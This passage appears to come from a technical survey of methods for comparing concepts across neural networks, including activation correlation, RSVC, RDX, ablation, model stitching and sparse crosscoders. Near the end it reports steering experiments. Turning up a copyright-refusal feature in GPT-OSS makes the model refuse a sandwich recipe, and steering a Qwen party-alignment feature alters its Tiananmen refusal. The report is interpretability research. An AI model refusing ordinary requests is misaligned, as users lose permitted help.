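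But their own control weakens the scores as evidence for the method, and the orderly pattern is better evidence. When they assigned the layers at random but kept the neuron matching, the correlation for the two Llama models was still 0.510. Across all six pairs of models, the full method beat random assignment by only 0.009 to 0.048, and random assignment beat the best-layer method in four of the six. A likely reason is that the full and random methods can both average predictions from several layers, while the best-layer method uses just one.

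When searching for concepts unique to one network, it is safer to compare each component with the components of several layers in the other network. Otherwise, a concept may seem to be missing when the other network represents it one layer earlier. The extra layers add candidate matches, so the baseline must include them.

### A checklist for reporting

A reader needs at least the following information to interpret a claim that two networks share a concept or that one lacks it.

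- The scores in both directions, with the number of components in each network and the layers they came from. In the example in the plane, these are 0.91 from three components to two, and 0.98 from two to three.
- The matching rule, including whether several components may have the same partner, and which average, if any, the researcher subtracted first.
- The threshold and how the researcher chose it, along with the number of shared components at a slightly lower and a slightly higher value. In the example, M has one unique component at any threshold between 0.77 and 0.98.
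- The score that the same procedure gives for a null baseline, in each direction. Random directions would give 0.41 and 0.61 in the example.
- The unmatched components themselves, with their concept examples and their closest rejected counterparts. A component that missed the threshold by 0.01 is a much weaker candidate for a unique concept than one with nothing similar in the other network.

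## Testing whether matched components behave alike

When two components lie close together in the semantic space, the foundation model represents their strongest examples similarly. The components may still respond to different inputs or play different roles in their networks.

Dreyer and colleagues' warning about zebra and boarfish stripes, originally about neurons within one network, also applies across networks. If a component in network M detects the zebra's stripes and one in network N detects the boarfish's, the two may have close embeddings but never fire on the same photograph. Even if both fire on every kind of stripe, they may have different effects. M's could raise the score for "zebra" while N's lowers the score for "horse".

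They found a similar case when comparing two versions of ResNet50. The standard version has a neuron for mop-like textures that helps it recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. The version trained for longer has a concept specific to the Komondor. The examples for both components may show white cords, but only the standard version's neuron contributes to recognising mops.

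### Correlating activations

The cheapest test of whether two components respond to the same inputs is co-activation similarity. Dravid and colleagues define it as the Pearson correlation between the activations of two neurons $u$ and $v$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{a_u(t)-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{a_v(t)-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Here $a_u(t)$ is the activation of $u$ at position $t$ in an image or text, and $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are its mean and standard deviation over all $N$ positions. Networks may divide their inputs differently, so Dravid and colleagues first convert the activations to a common grid or a shared sequence of text positions. With only one average per image, a neuron for horns and a neuron for hooves would correlate, because horns and hooves both appear in photographs of oxen. A grid helps distinguish the two neurons because they mostly fire in different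 places.

Two components with close embeddings but barely correlated activations may each cover part of a broader concept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two SAE features in the language model Pythia 160M that point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.76. One fires on "they" and the other on "he/she", and the two never fired together in the test data. Separate firing is weak evidence by itself that two features cover parts of the same concept, because it was even more common among pairs with dissimilar directions.

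One component may also be more selective than the other. Suppose N's component fires on all stripes, which appear at 1% of positions, and M's only on zebra stripes, at 0.25%. If each simply switches on or off, their correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0025\,(1-0.01)}{0.01\,(1-0.0025)}}\approx0.50$$

even though M's component never fires without N's. Or the components may agree only on their strongest examples, which are all that the semantic embedding takes into account.

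Sometimes two components' activations correlate strongly but their embeddings are far apart. This may be because the probe dataset nearly always shows two different things in the same place, such as a saddle on a horse's back. If so, the correlation should disappear on a second dataset that shows them separately. If it persists, one of the embeddings is probably wrong, as with the branch component whose crops also contain a bird.

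Typical correlations can fall below the usual thresholds. *SharedSAE* (2026) paired each feature in one language model's SAE with the most correlated feature in another model's SAE. The median correlation was 0.44, so a threshold of 0.7 would leave most features without a counterpart. When the paper matched the raw dimensions of the models' internal states instead, the median was 0.14.

### Predicting a concept from all the neurons

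Pairwise correlation can easily miss a concept that is spread over several neurons. Suppose the activation of one neuron in M is the sum of the activations of $m$ uncorrelated neurons in N, all with the same variance. Its correlation with each of them is $1/\sqrt m$, or 0.5 for four neurons and 0.25 for sixteen. One-to-one matching with a threshold of 0.7 would miss the concept in N whenever $m$ is above 2, although N's neurons together determine it exactly.

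*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, by Kondapaneni and colleagues, introduced RSVC, a method that uses regression to find such concepts. RSVC first applies the matrix factorisation described earlier, $A\approx UW$, to each network separately. For each class, it extracts ten concepts from 100 images, each cut into 16 patches. The two networks may assign different images to the same class, so RSVC pools both sets of images. It then keeps each network's concept directions $W$ fixed and recomputes the strengths $U$ for all the pooled patches.

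Next, they try to predict the strength $u$ of one concept in the first network from the activations $A_2$ of all the second network's neurons on the same $n$ patches:

$$\min_{w}\;\frac1n\lVert A_2w-u\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The last term penalises the total size of the weights $w$ and sets many of them to zero. Without it, the regression could easily overfit, because some classes supply as few as 80 patches while the compared layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths on new images. A score near 1 means that a weighted sum of the second network's neurons follows the concept closely, and a score near 0 means that the regression found no such sum.

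Kondapaneni and colleagues compute this score in both directions. They also predict each network's concepts from its own activations. Even these predictions aren't perfect, so their scores give a realistic upper limit for the score between two networks.

The penalty limits how thinly a network can spread a concept before RSVC misses it. In the example with $m$ neurons, if we standardise the activations, the formula gives each neuron a weight of $1/\sqrt m-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value they use, every neuron gets zero weight when a concept is spread evenly over 400 or more neurons. (Many software packages halve the squared error, which lowers this limit to 100.) They found that a larger penalty reduced the similarity scores, which is consistent with this limit.

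Kondapaneni and colleagues also have a faster version, which correlates the extracted concepts directly and keeps the best match for each. They use it to screen many pairs of layers and treat the result as a noisy lower bound, because it can underestimate similarity when the factorisation divides concepts differently in the two networks. Suppose it finds a single concept for a dog's ears and snout in one network, but a separate concept for each in the other. If ears and snouts vary independently and by the same amount, the best correlation is only 0.71, although both networks represent both parts.

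### A pink square and a barbell

A test of whether RSVC can detect a known difference used two ResNet-18 networks trained to recognise bird species. In the first network's training data, 70% of the pictures of the common eider, a sea duck, had a small pink square at a random position, which made the square a useful clue. In the second network's training data, half of the pictures of every species had the square, which made it useless for telling species apart. At test time, every eider picture had a square, but only some of the patches cut from each picture contained it.

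One of the first network's eider concepts responded mainly to the square. The second network scored close to zero for that concept but high for two other eider concepts, the bird's black and white plumage and the water behind it. So RSVC found the planted difference without making the other two concepts look different. But this is an easy case, since the square looks like nothing else in the pictures. Both networks also identified only about 34% of the test birds correctly.

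The researchers then compared four pairs of networks:

- ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with accuracies of 70.6% and 79.8% on ImageNet.
- ViT-S and ViT-L, a small and a large vision transformer, with 81.3% and 85.8%.
- ResNet-50 and ViT-S, which perform about equally well but have different architectures.
- DINO and MAE, two vision transformers pretrained in different ways without labels, then fine-tuned on bird photographs.

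They also estimated each concept's importance to the network's decisions by increasing its strength from zero to its actual value and averaging how sensitive the class score was to the concept along the way.

Most concepts scored above 0.6 across networks. Low-scoring concepts in the ResNets often had little importance, but every pair except DINO and MAE had several important concepts with low or medium scores. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that concepts of medium similarity and medium importance account for most of the differences between models, although in some pairs one model also learns important concepts that the other lacks.

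One ResNet-50 concept for the class "barbell" responded to hands and arms lifting a barbell. Predictions of this concept's response from ViT-S were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures with hands, people or squat racks. The researchers suggest that ViT-S has no feature for hands lifting weights. ResNet-50's neurons couldn't reproduce a ViT-S concept for mixed fruit that included strawberries.

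These are good candidates for unique concepts, but they don't show that the information is absent from the whole network. For ResNets, RSVC averages the activations over all positions. For vision transformers, it uses only the class token, a vector that collects information for the final decision. ViT-S might still represent the hands in the vectors for individual image tiles, or in an earlier layer.

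Retraining the same network with a different random seed gives some idea of how large a difference must be to be meaningful. Two ResNet-18 networks trained from different seeds had highly similar concepts. Leaving 169 classes of waterbirds out of the training data cut accuracy from 34% to 25% but only slightly increased the number of dissimilar concepts, whereas adding pictures of cars increased it much more. DINO and MAE had an average similarity of 0.80. Two copies of DINO that differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning scored 0.89, so the seed could account for roughly half of the gap between DINO and MAE's score and a perfect one.

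When Kondapaneni and colleagues raised the number of extracted concepts from 10 to 20 per class, the number of dissimilar concepts grew disproportionately. A count of unique concepts from RSVC therefore means little without the number of concepts extracted per class.

### Replacing a concept with its prediction

A low score might come from images on which the concept hardly affects the decision. The replacement test checks for this. It changes one concept at a time in the first network:

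1. Copy the first network's concept strengths $U_1$ and replace the column for one concept with the strengths predicted from the second network.
2. Multiply the result by $W_1$ to get a set of activations for the first network.
3. Run these activations through the first network's final classification layer.
4. Repeat the steps with strengths predicted from the first network's own activations, and compare the results.

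The lower the similarity, the more the activations changed. The class scores also changed more for important concepts, but they barely changed when an unimportant concept was replaced. For DINO and MAE, smaller drops in similarity produced changes about as large as in the other pairs.

The test shows whether the first network's decisions depend on what the second network's activations fail to predict. It can't show whether the second network uses the concept in the same way, or at all, because it never runs the second network's classification layer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a probe, a small model that reads a property from another model's activations, to detect whether a language model was processing a true or a false statement. SAE features that matched only the probe's weights mostly affected the probe's reading, while features that also mattered to the model's own answers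 changed its behaviour more. Just as a probe can read information that a model barely uses, RSVC's regression can predict a concept from neurons that contribute little to the second network's decisions.

### Finding differences without a dictionary

RSVC can only compare the concepts that its factorisation extracts. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, show that this can hide small but important differences. They compared two versions of a small network that recognises handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, one from early in training with 94% accuracy and one from the end with 98%. Matrix factorisation produced nearly the same example images for both versions. The versions differed mainly on ambiguous digits, which activated the concepts too weakly to appear among the strongest examples.

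Their alternative, RDX, doesn't extract concepts from either network. It looks for groups of images that are close together in network A but far apart in network B. For every image $i$, it ranks all the others by distance in each network. If image $j$ has rank $D^A_{ij}$ in A and $D^B_{ij}$ in B, the difference is

$$G_{ij}=\tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{D^A_{ij}-D^B_{ij}}{\min(D^A_{ij},D^B_{ij})}\right)$$

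where $\gamma$ controls how quickly large values level off. Dividing by the smaller rank emphasises close neighbours. A change from rank 1 in A to rank 101 in B gives a fraction of −100, while a change from 500 to 600 gives only −0.2. RDX converts the values so that large negative differences become strong links between images, then clusters the images by these links. It discards the cluster with the weakest links and shows a small set of images from each of the others.

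The best evidence for RDX comes from tests in which researchers deliberately planted a difference between two representations. In one test, they trained two networks on upright and vertically flipped digits, one with the same label for both versions of a digit and the other with separate labels. RDX showed that the first network grouped flipped and upright digits together and the second didn't, while factorisation and ordinary clustering gave confusing results. In another test, they represented bird photographs by 112 scores for named concepts, then made a second version without the score for spotted wings. RDX found groups that mixed spotted and plain wings only in the second version.

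RDX also scored better than the other methods on a measure of how often two images in a displayed group are closer in A than in B. This measure favours RDX, because RDX searches for exactly such pairs.

Some differences disappear if we apply a linear transformation to one network's activations. RDX can first fit a transformation that makes the two networks as similar as possible according to CKA, so the remaining differences are more likely to be fundamental. After this step, DINOv2 still separated tan gibbons from gibbons with white fur on their chins, while DINO mixed them.

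The method has practical limits. It stores a distance for every pair of images, and it was tested on at most about 5,000 images. It has to split a gradual property such as roundness into separate groups. In a comparison of maple species, only some of the groups it found corresponded to differences in classification. The clustering returns groups however small the differences are, so a useful baseline is its output for two copies of the same network trained from different seeds.

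### What components do in their networks

Concept examples show what activates a component. To learn what the component does, a researcher has to examine its effects on later layers and the output. Dreyer and colleagues' relevance scores help with this using relatively little computation, by estimating how much each neuron contributes to each class. In ResNet50v2, a watermark neuron was highly relevant to "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe". If another network's watermark neuron contributed to different classes, both networks would have the concept but use it for different shortcuts.

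For language models, a researcher can also describe the words that a component makes more likely. *From Input to Output* (2026) did this for SAE features and found that the effect often differed in meaning from the input. One feature responded to text about eligibility for a programme and promoted words such as "apply" and "file". Another responded to progress, but its effect involved British English conventions, which have no established connection to progress. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that descriptions based on inputs better predicted what activates a feature, those based on outputs better predicted its effects, and combining them predicted both best. A comparison could therefore embed both descriptions and require a match on each.

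Ablation, which means removing a component and measuring what changes, is a more direct test. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used it to check SAE directions that had been matched to known features by cosine similarity. Removing better-matched directions tended to have more specific effects, but the correlation was only 0.66. In a poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched directions never fired when their feature appeared alone, including one with a cosine similarity of 0.92, high enough to count as a successful match. In a good SAE, two of the 22 also never fired when their feature appeared alone, despite cosine similarities above 0.9999.

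The effect of an ablation also depends on the inputs used. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature may fire whenever a model has to copy a word, yet affect different outputs depending on the prompt.

Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, tested how well semantic names predict function. They fine-tuned CLIP to recognise 13 patterns in financial charts, which raised its accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between image tiles. For each head, the researchers found the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights that determine what information the head passes on, then named those directions using CLIP's text vectors. Of the 96 heads, 41 had a direction with a chart-related name. No head had one when the researchers repeated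 the fine-tuning with the same images but replaced the chart descriptions with generic text.

Removing 56 of the named directions reduced accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The researchers also tested whether removing the directions named after a chart pattern affected that pattern at least twice as much as the others. It did not for any of the six patterns they could test. The named directions were therefore useful for the task as a whole, but their names did not show which pattern each one helped to recognise.

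The method of removing the directions may partly explain this failure, because it also removed whatever the original CLIP had used them for. On average, the weights along a removed direction were 28 times as large as the change from fine-tuning.

Liao and colleagues also show why a small ablation effect doesn't prove that a component is useless. Undoing all the changes to this group of weights left accuracy on charts at 98.5%. Yet a network that kept only these changes recovered 81% of the improvement, so other weights could evidently do much the same job. Undoing the changes also had an effect that the accuracy figure doesn't show, reducing the correct answer's average lead over the next best from 7.6 to 6.1.

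Redundancy can therefore make a comparison of two networks misleading. In the earlier example, where M has 100 dog neurons and N has one, removing a single dog neuron may barely affect M but badly damage N, even if all these neurons do the same kind of work. It is safer to remove every neuron for the concept in each network, compare the effects on each class, and measure changes in the scores as well as in accuracy.

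Another option is stitching, which Csiszárik and colleagues used to join two networks with a fitted map, but the map can be too flexible. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, reached high accuracy in small ResNets when they passed activations from a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the map produced activations different from those the earlier layer normally receives, but with similar results. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that requiring the activations to match directly can be too strict, because some differences don't affect later layers. It instead trains the map to reproduce the receiving network's activations in the layers after the join.

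### When two networks use the same algorithm

Even if many components match, the networks may combine them differently. Researchers can check this by proposing an algorithm and testing whether each network follows it. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, they link each step of the algorithm to part of the network's activations, change both, and see whether the algorithm's output still agrees with the network's. This requires a good guess at the algorithm.

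In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without describing that algorithm. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every possible network, so their method, Congruity, creates variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.

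In each of $n$ trials, Congruity checks whether a network's activations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. It does this once for each network and adds a point each time the answer is yes. With $s$ as the total number of points, the score is

$$1-\left|\frac sn-1\right|$$

If both networks use the same algorithm, a network's own variants should be closer only about half the time, so $s$ is about $n$ and the score is near 1. If its own variants are always closer, $s$ is $2n$ and the score is 0.

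Sun and Toneva tested this on a task with known solutions, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and created 100 networks for each. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and only 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

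Sun and Toneva then applied the method to language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models do this in different ways. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them, although two cross-family pairs scored unexpectedly high. To create the variants, however, they used earlier findings about which parts of each model perform the task. For a new task, someone would have to identify the relevant parts first.

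They also prove that if two networks have similar outputs, a large enough difference between their activations rules out close equivalence. But similar activations guarantee near-equivalence only if all the ways of implementing each algorithm are similar to one another. Similar activations are therefore stronger evidence of equivalence when few other implementations are possible.

### An order for the tests

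The cheapest tests can run on every component, leaving the expensive ones for a shortlist.

1. Correlate the activations already stored from the probe dataset. For two layers of 2,048 neurons and 50,000 images, this takes about 200 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do in under a second. RDX can also run at this stage on a few thousand of the images.
2. Repeat the correlations on a second dataset of a different kind, which requires one more pass through both networks.
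3. For each component without a counterpart, try to predict its activations from all the neurons in the corresponding layer of the other network, then in neighbouring layers. For ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, RSVC took two and a half hours to compare the last layers over 1,000 classes on one graphics card.
4. Compare which outputs the shortlisted components affect. In the same RSVC comparison, estimating the importance of every concept took eleven and a half hours, so it makes sense to do this only for pairs that passed the earlier tests and for apparently unique concepts.
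5. Remove the shortlisted components from both networks, along with equally many random ones as a control. Each removal requires another run through the later layers.
6. Test whether the networks use the same algorithm only for a narrow task, and only after identifying the parts of each network that perform it.

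## Learning one set of concepts for both networks

The methods so far describe each network's components separately and then match them. With SAE features, the two dictionaries may differ for reasons unrelated to the networks, since even two SAEs trained on the same layer often find different features. The alternative is to train one dictionary for both networks, so that each feature has a direction in both and no matching is needed. Whether a concept counts as shared then depends on how strongly each network uses the feature and on the training objective.

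### One code, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder in what they call a preliminary note. A crosscoder takes the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ of two networks on the same input and computes one list of feature strengths, called the code:

$$f(x)=\phi\big(W_e^Ax^A+W_e^Bx^B+b\big)$$

The function $\phi$ sets most entries to zero. Each network has its own decoder, which rebuilds that network's activations from the common code:

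$$\hat x^A=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^A,\qquad \hat x^B=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^B$$

In the standard form, as Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) write it in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, training minimises the average over inputs of

$$\lVert x^A-\hat x^A\rVert^2+\lVert x^B-\hat x^B\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\big)$$

The last term, the sparsity penalty, includes the lengths of the decoder vectors. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

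Separate decoders solve the problem in the example of the two neurons and the rotation. One feature for wheels could have the direction $(1,0)$ in network A and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ in network B, even though no single neuron in B matches it.

To decide whether a feature belongs to one network, researchers compare the lengths of its two decoder vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use the relative decoder norm:

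$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

A feature with a value near 1 helps rebuild only A's activations, one with a value near 0 helps rebuild only B's, and one with a value near 0.5 helps rebuild both.

### Encoding from one network at a time

A crosscoder needs both networks' activations to compute its code, so it can't directly show what one network represents on its own. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, designed a joint dictionary, the Universal SAE, that encodes from a single network. Each network $i$ has an encoder $E_i$, which keeps only the strongest features, and a decoder $D_i$. Every training step picks one network at random, encodes its activations $X_i$ for a batch of images, and tries to rebuild the activations of all $M$ networks from that one code:

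$$\mathcal L=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big\lVert X_j-E_i(X_i)\,D_j\big\rVert_F$$

The step then adjusts only the chosen network's encoder and decoder. Each decoder therefore learns from its own network's codes, and each encoder learns to produce codes that every decoder can use.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a Universal SAE with 6,144 features on the last layers of DINOv2, SigLIP (a model similar to CLIP) and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. To see which networks used a feature, they calculated the share $p_i$ of its firings that came from each network and computed the firing entropy:

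$$-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i$$

This score is 1 if the feature fires equally often in all networks and 0 if it fires in only one. More than 1,000 features scored at or near 1, and a second group clustered around 0.6. With three networks, a feature that fires equally often in two and never in the third scores $\log2/\log3$, or 0.63, so the second group probably consists mostly of features that two of the networks share.

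Features that fire equally often in different networks can still fire on different inputs. When a feature fired in SigLIP, it fired at the same place in both other networks only 34% of the time on average. The rate was 33% for the classifier and 27% for DINOv2. For about the first 100 features, the rate was between 50% and 80%.

The researchers also conclude that the most important features are the most universal. They base this on a correlation of 0.63 between how often a feature fired in all three networks at once and how much it contributed to the reconstruction. Part of this correlation comes from the measures themselves, since a feature that fires often tends to score higher on both.

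Only 23% to 38% of the jointly learned features had a close counterpart (cosine similarity above 0.5) in an SAE trained on one of the networks alone. Thasarathan and colleagues take this as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. That may be true, but two SAEs trained separately on the same network would also learn partly different features, and the paper doesn't report how different.

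With a joint dictionary, researchers can also see how networks differ on a concept they share. For each network, Thasarathan and colleagues generated an image that activates the same feature as strongly as possible. For simple patterns such as curves, DINOv2's images showed the pattern at a larger scale than the other networks' images did. For a feature that fired on brown grass, some networks' images also contained birds.

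### The need for paired inputs

Both methods need activations from all networks on the same inputs. This is easy for two image classifiers, but two language models can divide the same text into different tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore go through both token sequences in parallel, extending the current stretch of text until both models' tokens spell out the same words, and then pair the activations there.

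Semantic matching does not require the two networks' concept examples to come from the same dataset. Two hospitals could therefore compare their skin-cancer networks without exchanging patient images, if both used the same foundation model. However, a concept missing from one hospital's images would then appear to exist only in the other hospital's network.

### Why a standard crosscoder misjudges exclusivity

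The sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive. Suppose a concept has strength 1 whenever it is present, and contributes a vector of length 1 to A's activations and one of length 0.3 to B's. The decoder lengths that minimise the loss are

$$\lVert d^A\rVert=1-\frac\lambda2,\qquad \lVert d^B\rVert=\max\Big(0.3-\frac\lambda2,\;0\Big)$$

With $\lambda=0.6$, these are 0.7 and 0. The relative decoder norm is exactly 1, so the concept appears to be absent from B, although the relative norm would be 0.77 without the penalty.

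The penalty also doesn't discourage the crosscoder from splitting a shared concept into two features. A single feature used for both networks incurs a penalty of $\lambda f(\lVert d^A\rVert+\lVert d^B\rVert)$. Two features that always fire together, one with a decoder vector only in A and the other only in B, incur the same total penalty and give the same reconstruction. If the crosscoder splits the concept this way, a researcher would count two unique concepts instead of one shared concept.

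Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of inputs, it ranks all feature activations by

$$f_i(x)\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\big)$$

and keeps only a fixed number of the largest. The activations that remain are no longer subject to a penalty that shrinks their decoder vectors. Splitting a concept also becomes wasteful, because it takes up two places instead of one. Dhimoila and colleagues point out that splitting could still happen if some features are so strong that rebuilding their noise separately for each network is worth more than representing a weak feature.

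BatchTopK doesn't remove the opposite bias, towards shared features. A feature with activation $f$ and decoder vectors of length 1 in both networks gets a ranking score of $2f$, but one with a decoder vector in only one network gets $f$. An exclusive feature therefore has to fire twice as strongly to rank as high. It also reduces the error in only one of the two reconstructions, so it is a poorer use of limited space.

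This bias shows up during training. Jiralerspong and Bricken created artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated networks. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features in language models tend to fire on more inputs and to be more polysemantic, plausibly because several exclusive concepts have to fit into the few features available for them.

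### Reserving features for each network

In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken proposed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary before training into features for A only ($I_A$), features for B only ($I_B$) and shared features ($I_S$). It minimises

$$\Big\lVert x^A-\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}f_i\,d_i^A\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert x^B-\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}f_i\,d_i^B\Big\rVert^2$$

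plus a term that revives features that have stopped firing. A feature in $I_A$ has no decoder vector in B, so B's reconstruction error can't pull it towards a shared concept. On the artificial data, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, but it usually also labelled more features as exclusive by mistake.

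The researchers then compared two pairs of openly available language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. For training, they used 100 million matched positions from web text and chats, and they reserved 5% of the features for exclusive use.

Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Unaltered, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Steering it towards the feature made it produce propaganda, and steering it away made it give a more truthful answer. Narrower features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to poorer countries. In Llama, a feature turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. The DeepSeek model also had a party-alignment feature, but because the model is descended from Qwen, this is a weaker replication than the same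 result in an unrelated model would be.

GPT-OSS had a feature that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. With the feature turned up, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. With it turned down, the model tried to reproduce protected texts but mostly made up the wording. This is the most impressive finding because the researchers hadn't known about the behaviour beforehand, whereas earlier work had led them to expect the political features.

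They verified these features in several ways:

- They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, independently of the crosscoder, and used it to carry each feature's direction across. They then steered both models and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. All the features named above received the highest exclusivity score, 5 out of 5.
- They steered the main features at several strengths on 30 prompts each. The party-alignment and American features had strong effects in their own models and almost none in the other.
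- They used prompts about other countries to check that the two political features didn't stand for propaganda or national pride in general. The models still brought up China and the United States.
- They repeated the Llama and Qwen comparison with other random seeds and smaller reserved sections. The broad party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, but the narrower Chinese features in only two or three.

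The new design also had better exclusivity scores overall, with its reserved features scoring 5 more often than the 500 most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder. Those 500 features still had decoder vectors in the other model. For the features on Llama's side, these vectors were on average about an eighth as long as the ones in Llama. The standard crosscoder found only one of the political features, a less exclusive version of party alignment. Both designs explained 0.817 of the variance.

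Most of the reserved features, however, did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. This is expected, because the researcher decides in advance how many features will be exclusive. If the method were applied to a network and an exact copy of it, 5% of the features would still be reserved, and all of them would be false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for producing candidates to test. They also stress that calling a feature exclusive is a claim about representation. Llama may be able to state the Chinese government's positions accurately, even though it has no direction that works like Qwen's.

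### A mixture of experts and a dense model

Chaudhari and colleagues modified the crosscoder differently to compare two small language models trained from scratch on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, and the other was a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared although their decoder vectors in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that the standard crosscoder overestimates what very different models have in common.

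We don't think the cosine similarities show this. Two networks trained independently have no common set of axes, so their directions for the same concept will usually be unrelated. Comparing decoder directions makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts from the model's weights.

They used a remedy from earlier work at Anthropic, which gives some features the same decoder vector in both models and a lower sparsity penalty. For a model and its fine-tuned version, that work recommended setting the penalty on these shared features to 0.1 to 0.2 times the penalty on the others. Here the ratio had to be about 0.7. The best crosscoder combined shared features with BatchTopK and explained about 87% of the variance.

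Comparisons of a model with its fine-tuned version usually produce three distinct groups of features when sorted by relative decoder norm: one for each model and one shared. In this case, no such groups were clearly visible, so the counts depend on where the researchers drew the lines. They used a version of the measure on which 0 means that only the mixture of experts has the feature and 1 that only the dense model has it:

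| Range | Label | Features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | mixture of experts only | 910 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | shared | 18,940 |
| 0.7 to 1 | dense only | 3,226 |

The word "only" is misleading because many of the exclusive features may be ones that both models use to different degrees. For example, a feature scores 0.3 on this scale if its decoder vector in the dense model is 60% as long as in the mixture of experts.

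The dense model had more exclusive features than the mixture of experts, but the study has no control to show how many to expect from two dense models with different seeds. The researchers also conclude that the mixture of experts learns more specialised features. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that its exclusive features fired more often than the shared ones, while the dense model's fired less often. They acknowledge that someone still needs to examine what the features mean.

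### Translation and consistency

The framework that Dhimoila and colleagues published in June 2026 helps to explain why joint dictionaries give such different results. Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be two networks' activations for the same input. For single inputs, the two kinds of alignment are:

$$\text{translation:}\quad D_j(E_i(x_i))=x_j\qquad\qquad\text{consistency:}\quad E_i(x_i)=E_j(x_j)$$

Translation and consistency each have a weaker form that applies only to distributions. Translation in distribution means that the translated activations have the same distribution as the second network's real ones. Consistency in distribution means that the two sets of codes have the same distribution. Neither requires the activations or codes to match for each individual input, such as a particular picture of a dog.

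If every decoder perfectly rebuilds its own network's activations, consistency implies translation, because the codes are equal and so $D_j(E_i(x_i))=D_j(E_j(x_j))=x_j$. Translation implies consistency only if $D_j$ never turns two different codes into the same activations. An SAE decoder can easily break this condition because it has more features than the layer has dimensions. For example, suppose network A's encoder uses feature 7 for wheels and network B's uses feature 12, and both decoders have a wheel direction at 7 and at 12. Translation then works perfectly even though the codes differ. If we looked at which features fired in which network, we would count wheels as two concepts, each unique to one network. Dhimoila and colleagues argue that a Universal SAE can get stuck in this state, because nothing in its loss discourages it.

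To test this, they trained SAEs on the same three image models that Thasarathan and colleagues used. The translation score measures both how well one network's code rebuilds the other's activations and whether a classifier built from one network's feature directions still works with the other's. The consistency score measures whether a classifier trained on one network's codes works on the other's codes. Both scores are averages, and 0 means failure.

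| What training added to reconstruction | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| both | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| both, in distribution only | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| both, in distribution, plus 10% paired inputs | 0.729 | 0.813 |
| the same with 1% paired | 0.732 | 0.795 |
| the same with 0.1% paired | 0.602 | 0.544 |

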